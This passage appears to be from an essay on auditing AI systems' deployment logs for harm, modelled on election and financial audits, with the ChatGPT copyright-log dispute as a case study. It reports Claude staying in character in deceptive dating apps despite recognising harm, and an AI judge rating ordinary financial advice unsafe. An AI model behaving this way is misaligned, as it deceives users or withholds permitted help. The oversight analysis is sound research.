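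The counts would also have to be unusually precise. In a log of 10 million interactions, a 0.1% difference between the bills and the log is 10,000 interactions, ten times the harm limit. Retries, dropped connections and automated checks could easily produce a difference of that size. The developer would have to explain almost all of it, and the auditor would have to verify the explanations.

A count of a structural tag is easier to use. In the earlier example of an agent's posts to another company's website, the auditor only had to account for 500 missing posts. For most harms that need a particular tool, this kind of count is probably the best independent one available.

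### How financial auditors look for missing entries

Financial auditors choose which records to start from based on the error they are looking for. To check that recorded sales really happened, they pick entries in the accounts and look for the delivery notes behind them. They start from delivery notes and look for the matching entries when checking that the accounts include every sale, because a sample drawn from the accounts can't include a sale that nobody entered.

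Auditors treat debts similarly because companies have a reason to leave them out. They check bills and payments from the weeks after the accounts close to see whether the company should have recorded the debt earlier. They may also write to suppliers that the company reports owing nothing. Sampling by reported dollar value would never select these suppliers.

An AI auditor could likewise start from interactions that outsiders recorded and check that each one is in the log. Developers could make this easier by giving every customer a receipt containing the hash of each interaction. Software can then compare the receipts with the log without anyone having to read the interactions.

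The arithmetic for missing interactions is the same as for harm. If the auditor traces 299,572 randomly chosen outside records and finds them all in the log, fewer than 100 interactions are probably missing. Assuming that any missing ones are harmful, the auditor then has to rule out 900 harmful interactions in the log rather than 1,000, which takes about 33,300 readings instead of 29,956.

The risk limit is still 5%. If the system had 1,000 or more harmful interactions, then either at least 100 are missing from the log or at least 900 are in it. The check for that case has at most a 5% chance of passing, and the auditor certifies the claim only if both checks pass.

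This would make it practical to check whether the logs are complete rather than assume it, but only if the outside records are a random sample of all interactions. Customers' copies aren't, because they come only from customers who keep copies and are willing to share them. Someone who used the system to plan a crime won't volunteer their copy. Records from a network provider cover traffic more evenly, but if the traffic is encrypted, they may show only when each request arrived and how large it was.

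### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

In a copyright case in New York, the two sides disagreed about who may search a sample of users' conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. They asked for users' conversations to find out how often it does so.

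OpenAI (2025) gives its account of the negotiations in a court filing. The company stores old conversations compressed and told the publishers that it couldn't search them without decompressing billions, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August 2025 they chose the conversations using a list of metadata OpenAI had supplied.

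In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search it with agreed terms and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, based on the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant.

OpenAI also argued that the order would expose the private lives of people who had nothing to do with the case. Users ask ChatGPT about their finances and immigration status, or for help with an intimate letter. Removing their names may not protect them. After AOL released the searches of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two New York Times reporters identified one of them. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI compared the demand to letting people who sue Google dig through the emails of tens of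 millions of Gmail users. The publishers replied that the privacy concern was a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

OpenAI could cite a precedent from a case against the weight-loss company Noom, in which a judge had ordered a search for relevant chats instead of the release of all chats from 2,500 users.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November 2025. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang reasoned that conversations without the publishers' content could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Wang found that three safeguards protected users well enough: reducing tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting the use of the data by court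 order.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

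The judges' reported reasons don't depend on how many relevant conversations OpenAI's search would have missed, which would matter most to an auditor. The 99.99% figure is a good argument about privacy, but it is a poor argument about what evidence an auditor needs, because in the running example 99.99% of the log is harmless even when the harm limit has been reached, and a clean sample consists entirely of harmless interactions. An auditor who received only the developer's matches and found no harm in them couldn't tell whether the sample was clean or the search had missed the harmful interactions.

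A compromise was possible in principle. Suppose OpenAI's search had found 500 relevant conversations. To show that it had missed fewer than 50, the publishers would have needed to check a random sample of about 1.2 million of the remaining conversations and find no relevant ones. They would have had to search the sample with their own software, since nobody could read that many, but about 94% of the conversations would not have been disclosed.

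### What happened to the sample

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Wang also found that OpenAI's witness hadn't been properly prepared and that the pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, according to the order as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

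The News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court in July to penalise OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI told them it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it already had tools to do so, and that by June 2023 it had assembled the 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. If this is right, the publishers accepted a smaller sample partly because of a false account of what was technically possible. An auditor who negotiates a sample size with a developer may also have to trust the developer's account.

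The motion also alleges that OpenAI continued to delete conversations after a May 2025 order to preserve them. More than a million of the conversations the publishers had selected were gone by the time OpenAI retrieved the sample, and OpenAI replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers argue that the sample now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question.

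OpenAI responded on 14 August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the penalties. As of 2 November, it had not yet ruled on whether it could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

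Whoever is right about the motives, the sample was vulnerable because the publishers selected it while OpenAI still held the contents of the conversations and, by the publishers' account, those contents could still be deleted. The metadata list fixed which conversations existed but not what was in them.

Election auditors count a missing card against the reported winner. Under the same rule, each of the million lost conversations would count as one that reproduced an article, and the rate in the sample would be at least 5%, more than 800 times the publishers' highest estimate. Replacing lost conversations is reasonable only if the losses are unrelated to what the conversations contained.

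OpenAI relied on the same assumption in an earlier argument. According to the court's order in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), the company argued that the few conversations it had destroyed couldn't matter much beside the tens of billions it had kept. This would be true if the deletions were random. But if people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall delete their chats more often than others do, the remaining billions can't make up for the loss.

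The sample also excluded deleted and temporary chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) adds that it didn't affect business, education or API customers. A certificate based on such a sample would cover only consumer chats that users had kept.

### Legal duties to keep logs

American courts require a company to preserve records once it knows, or should know, that they may be relevant to a lawsuit. This duty serves the parties to a case and doesn't oblige a developer to keep logs for a future auditor. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes how the company fought the demand to retain all conversations, including those users had deleted, and restored users' control over them.

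Courts treat lost records more leniently than election audits treat missing ballot cards. If a company fails to preserve electronic records and this harms the other side, a federal court may order measures to repair the harm. The court may presume that the records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to keep them from being used in the case.

The EU AI Act goes further for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as some that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically. The companies that provide or use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the authorities can demand access. The rules don't cover every chatbot, require a log of every word, or give private auditors a right to see the logs.

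The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, however, bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. OpenAI holds logs in searchable tables for about 30 days before deleting or compressing them, according to the News Plaintiffs. An auditor who draws a sample within that period can ask the company to keep the small number of conversations selected. If the auditor draws the sample a year later, those conversations may no longer exist.

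### Access and verification

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much an audit relies on the developer's word. They describe the first as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At the second, which they set as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors can rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusion. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

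A certificate based on the developer's own log and tags would rank near the bottom of this scale, however small its statistical risk. The 5% covers only the risk of a misleading random sample, and no one can put a similar figure on the chance that the developer has left something out.

Auditors could compute the tags themselves. Tagging 10 million conversations would cost about $4,900 at the rate Anthropic reported for Clio, so money is hardly an obstacle. The auditor should choose the tagging method after the developer has committed to the log, so that nobody can tailor the entries to the method. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to define their own measures instead of checking ones the company picked. Independent tags would remove the developer's influence over what gets flagged, but they could still miss harm. They also require the auditor's software to process every conversation,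 which brings back the privacy problem from the ChatGPT case.

Giving auditors access on the developer's premises reduces that problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI systems summarise what the auditors can't see directly. Summaries would be a poor basis for judging harm, because the auditor would have to trust the system that wrote them.

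In the New York case, the publishers' experts had to travel to a single room in San Francisco and use OpenAI's laptops to inspect its training data. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI said that the Times had asked for a change to the machine, that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that no data were lost. An auditor working on the developer's equipment needs an independent record of what happens on it to help settle such disputes.

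Tamper-evident logs, in which a hash ties each new entry to those before it, cost little to run. They show whether anyone has changed or removed an entry since the last published hash. Developers would have to respect users' right to delete conversations, for example by deleting the text and keeping only its hash. A deleted conversation that the auditor later samples would still count as harmful, so the auditor should sample soon after each hash is published.

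Verified computation could let a developer prove that it ran an agreed program on the committed log without revealing the log. One approach uses a mathematical proof that anyone can check. Another uses a chip that certifies which program it ran, but this shifts some of the trust to the chip's maker. If OpenAI had searched the ChatGPT sample this way, the publishers could have known that it applied the agreed search terms to all 20 million conversations.

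They still couldn't have known whether the search terms were well chosen. The result of a word search is also far easier to prove than the output of a large AI classifier, because proving the classifier's output can take many times as much computation as running it. The proof covers only the log that the developer committed to, so the auditor would still need receipts, bills or a tool provider's records to find interactions missing from it.

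## Where the comparison fails even with perfect tags

Even if the log is complete and every tag is right, someone has to read each sampled interaction and decide whether it is harmful. Reading a ballot is easier, and election auditors can count every ballot if the sample doesn't support the result.

### Reading a ballot and judging a reply

In Colorado's 2022 audit, boards compared 233,223 votes on 6,454 cards with the voting system's records. *Colorado's Risk-Limiting Tabulation Audits* (McBurnett, 2023) reports 186 discrepancies, or 0.08% of the votes. In a tentative breakdown, 116 came from boards pulling the wrong ballot, 44 from boards entering the votes incorrectly, and only one from a mark whose meaning was unclear.

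The state can investigate such cases by looking at the ballot again. The Colorado Department of State's *2025 Coordinated Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* explains that counties send in an image of every ballot with a discrepancy, and state staff work out the most likely cause. The staff don't consider their findings definitive, but they have the marked paper ballot as evidence.

Harm in a reply is harder to recognise, and OpenAI's clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used shared instructions to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.4 is usually the lowest acceptable score. They disagreed most on replies about suicide and self-harm.

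The psychiatrists disagreed consistently, with average ratings up to 1.69 points apart on a 5-point scale. Interviews showed that they had different clinical philosophies, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture. Neither more readers nor a larger sample can resolve this kind of disagreement. Suppose the log contains 300 replies that any psychiatrist would call harmful and 1,200 that only the most cautious would. The claim that it contains fewer than 1,000 harmful replies is then false for the most cautious psychiatrists and true for the rest. The auditor has to write down a definition of harm before drawing the sample, and the certificate applies only to that definition.

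Careful procedures may help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), experienced clinicians followed a rigorous coding process, and an AI model's safety ratings matched theirs well. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people whether a reply broke one specific rule, and they agreed 88.9% of the time.

Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every case has the same answer. Two people who each mark a random 1% of interactions as harmful, without reading them, will agree about 98% of the time. Researchers therefore also report kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

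Several other recent studies report kappa for judgments about chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, applied 28 labels to the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. *AICompanionBench* (2026) covers conversations with AI companions, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) covers replies from AI models acting as counsellors.

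| Study | Who was compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Pairs of people | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | An AI model and people | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| Moore and colleagues | Three people per message | – | 0.61 |
| Moore and colleagues | An AI model and the majority of those people | 77.9% | 0.57 |
| *AICompanionBench* | AI models and a person | – | 0.59 |
| *MHSafeEval* | An AI model and two experts | 77.9% to 86.8% | 0.33 to 0.39 |

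The figures in the last row come from a test set of mostly harmful replies. They imply that one expert called 82 of 91 replies harmful. The AI model caught 75 of those, but it also flagged 5 of the 9 that the expert considered harmless. Nine replies are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. But because almost everything in a deployment log is harmless, that rate determines how many cases need a second look.

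AI judges also disagree with each other, more on some subjects than on others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models assess replies to about 350 queries. The models gave fairly similar safety verdicts on violence and other overt harm. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by rating most replies unsafe, on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice.

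In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), kappa between pairs of automated safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, but the overall trends were similar across judges. Agreement on trends may be enough to compare two models, but not for a clean-sample audit, where a single verdict can decide whether the log passes.

### What reader error does to the sample

Suppose the auditor has settled the definition, but the reader catches only 80% of the harmful interactions in the sample. At the harm limit, each draw then finds harm with a probability of 0.8 × 0.0001, so the auditor needs about a quarter more draws:

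| Share of harm that the reader catches | Readings from the whole log | Readings from the 2% tagged set |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29,956 | 598 |
| 80% | 37,446 | 748 |
| 60% | 49,928 | 998 |

People looking for something rare may well do as badly as in the last row. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites increases from 10% to as much as 30–40%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners have the same problem.

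These people were searching images, not text. The effect may also depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which it appeared only when people were told whether their answers were right, and a log reader usually isn't told. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more things as belonging to a category as real examples became rarer. In a log audit, that would produce more false alarms.

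The auditor can measure the reader's catch rate by mixing known harmful interactions into the sample. These planted cases could also keep the reader alert. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which a short run of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report the rare ones that followed. But planted cases can be easier to spot than real ones, a problem that can also arise in tests of tagging software.

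False alarms also add work. If the reader wrongly flags 1% of harmless interactions, a sample of 29,956 will produce about 300 false alarms and a sample of 598 about 6. Any one of them would make the audit fail under the clean-sample rule, so a second reviewer has to check them all. Targeting therefore makes the second review about fifty times smaller too.

The second reviewer may also dismiss real harm. If the first reader catches 80% of it and the second confirms 90% of what the first caught, the two stages together identify only 72%. The sample sizes then rise to about 41,600 and 831.

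An AI judge could do all the reading if the auditor corrected for its errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to do this when certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. People label a small set of replies to estimate how often the judge catches failures and how often it raises false alarms. The auditor then works out what share the judge would flag if the true rate were exactly at the limit:

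false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × limit.

The model passes only if the judge flags clearly less than this, with a margin for the uncertainty in both estimates.

With a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the judge would flag 1.0079% of the whole log at the harm limit and 1% if there were no harm. To tell these two cases apart, the auditor would need a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. By the paper's formula, people would have to label more than 4 million harmless interactions to have even a 50% chance of certifying a log with no harm.

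In the 2% tagged set, the two figures are 1.395% and 1%, and about 1,700 labels would be enough. But people could complete the audit themselves by reading 748 interactions. The method is better suited to common failures, as in Feng and colleagues' main illustration, which uses a 25% limit.

### Harm spread over many interactions

The votes on a ballot card don't depend on the other cards, but an interaction with an AI system can look harmless when read alone and still be part of something harmful.

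Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people on these apps and sent about 2.36 million messages. It talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep chatting. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic found that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange".

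If those messages were in the log of 10 million, a sample of 29,956 would include about 7,000 of them. A reader who saw each message in isolation could correctly judge nearly all of them harmless. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its recorded reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. An auditor might have discovered the fraud from one of those exchanges.

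Sampling whole accounts would give the auditor a better chance of recognizing harm and, as with whole conversations, would take about as much reading. If the 10 million interactions come from 200,000 accounts with 50 interactions each, the auditor would read 598 accounts to certify that fewer than 1,000 were involved in harm.

Reading whole accounts would also reveal harm that builds up across one person's conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request may look harmless unless the reader knows about warning signs in an earlier conversation. To give ChatGPT that context, OpenAI has a model write short notes about serious safety concerns and keeps the notes for a limited time. An auditor who samples single conversations would need the same notes or the earlier conversations.

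Accounts vary greatly in size, and some are too long to read. The 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages per person. At ten seconds a message, reading one person's history would take about 57 hours. An auditor who skipped the longest accounts might miss some of the worst harm. Chatbots' claims to be sentient, for example, were much more common in longer conversations. Reading a whole account also exposes far more of a person's private life than reading one reply.

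Sometimes even a whole account looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Its purpose became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses and details recorded with the requests, and in one campaign it also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

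An auditor would therefore have to check each account in the sample for links to other accounts. If 5,000 of the 200,000 accounts belonged to one network, a sample of 598 would include about 15 of them, but the auditor would have difficulty recognising that they were linked. The auditor also can't draw a random sample of networks, because nobody has a list of them.

### After a failed audit

A full hand count can replace a wrong election result before the wrong candidate takes office. A log audit can limit the chance of a false certificate, but it can't undo harm already done to users.

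Reading the whole log would give the actual number of harmful interactions, but it would take one person about 83 working years. With perfect tags, the auditor would need to read only the 200,000 tagged interactions, which 20 people could do in about a month. But two teams with different ideas of harm would get different totals, and no law determines which total is final.

An option that takes less reading is to publish the limit that the sample supports. If the auditor finds three harmful interactions in 29,956 readings, they can be 95% confident that the log contains fewer than about 2,600. The auditor has to commit to reporting the limit this way whatever the sample contains. A sample with no harmful interactions would still support a limit of 1,000.

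The developer could also agree in advance to take corrective steps if a log fails the audit. In its 2025 work on sensitive conversations, for example, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and measured the results. In the dating-app case, Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other companies whose models the studio was using. A contract or regulation could require such steps, or require the developer to withdraw a feature until a later log passes. The developer could also warn users who had received dangerous advice, if it could identify them.

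Without such an agreement, a developer that fails might ask for another sample. If the log contains exactly 1,000 harmful interactions, each new sample of 29,956 has a 5% chance of being clean, meaning it contains none of them. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one clean sample is about 40%. A sequential test avoids this problem because it keeps the earlier results. Publishing failed attempts would also reveal repeated attempts.

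### A model that keeps changing

Once an election is over, the votes don't change. A certificate for an AI log covers past traffic, and the developer may already have replaced the model that produced it.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 met its standards in 92% of difficult test conversations about mental health, up from 27% for the previous version. The update kept the GPT-5 name, but a certificate based on earlier traffic would have been out of date. By May 2026, the default model was GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools also change.

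Users also change their behaviour when a new model comes out. Anthropic says that when it released a model during a campaign by MiniMax, one of the three Chinese companies, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Past traffic may therefore be a poor guide to how people will use the next model.

A certificate that covers two models can hide a problem with the newer one. Suppose the developer replaces the model halfway through a log of 10 million interactions. The old model produced no harmful interactions, and the new one produced 800. The certificate's claim of fewer than 1,000 harmful interactions is true, but if the new model handles all of the next 10 million at the same rate of 0.016%, it will produce about 1,600 harmful ones.

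The auditor could certify each model or each month separately. If the log covers a year and the limit is 0.01% in each month, twelve audits would take about 350,000 readings in total without tags, or about 7,000 if 2% of the log were tagged. Targeting could therefore make frequent audits practical. Election officials have a similar reason to use it for small contests, and McBurnett reports that Boulder did so in auditing its 2023 mayoral race.

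### Minor and catastrophic harm

A wrong cast-vote record can change the winner's lead by at most two votes. Harm from an AI system has no such limit, but a simple count gives a rude reply the same weight as serious help with a biological weapon.

The total number of problematic messages can fall even as a chatbot becomes more dangerous. In the conversations Moore and colleagues studied, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, for example because they flattered the user. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in only 69 messages, but in about a tenth of those cases the chatbot encouraged self-harm or helped with it. If an update halved the flattery but doubled the encouragement of self-harm, the total would still fall.

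The auditor could give each type of harm a weight, such as 1 point for a rude reply and 1,000 for a catastrophe. Certifying that the log contains fewer than 1,000 points would then require reading about 95% of it, because a single catastrophe would make the claim false. Unlike a financial auditor, who knows each account's reported value in advance, a log auditor doesn't know how severe a harm is until someone reads the entry.

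Separate limits for each level of severity are more practical. The developer might claim fewer than 1,000 minor harms, fewer than 10 serious ones and no catastrophes. The required sample grows quickly as the limit approaches zero. These figures assume a reader who never misses harm, a clean sample, and draws without replacement, which makes a real difference once the sample is a large part of the log:

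| Claim | Readings from the whole log | Readings from the 2% tagged set |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 harmful interactions | about 29,900 | about 600 |
| Fewer than 100 | about 295,000 | about 5,900 |
| Fewer than 10 | about 2,590,000 | about 51,800 |
| None | 9,500,000 | 190,000 |

Targeting cuts the work by a factor of about fifty in every row, but certifying that there are no harmful interactions still requires reading 95% of the tagged set.

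Reader error makes that claim even harder to support. A reader who catches 80% of harm has a 20% chance of missing a single catastrophic interaction even after reading everything, so one reader can't meet a 5% risk limit. Two such readers working separately would both miss it only 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated. Having two people read everything is manageable if the category is narrow enough. If perfect tags narrowed the search to 2,000 interactions that could have given serious help with a biological weapon, each reader could read them all in about 33 hours.
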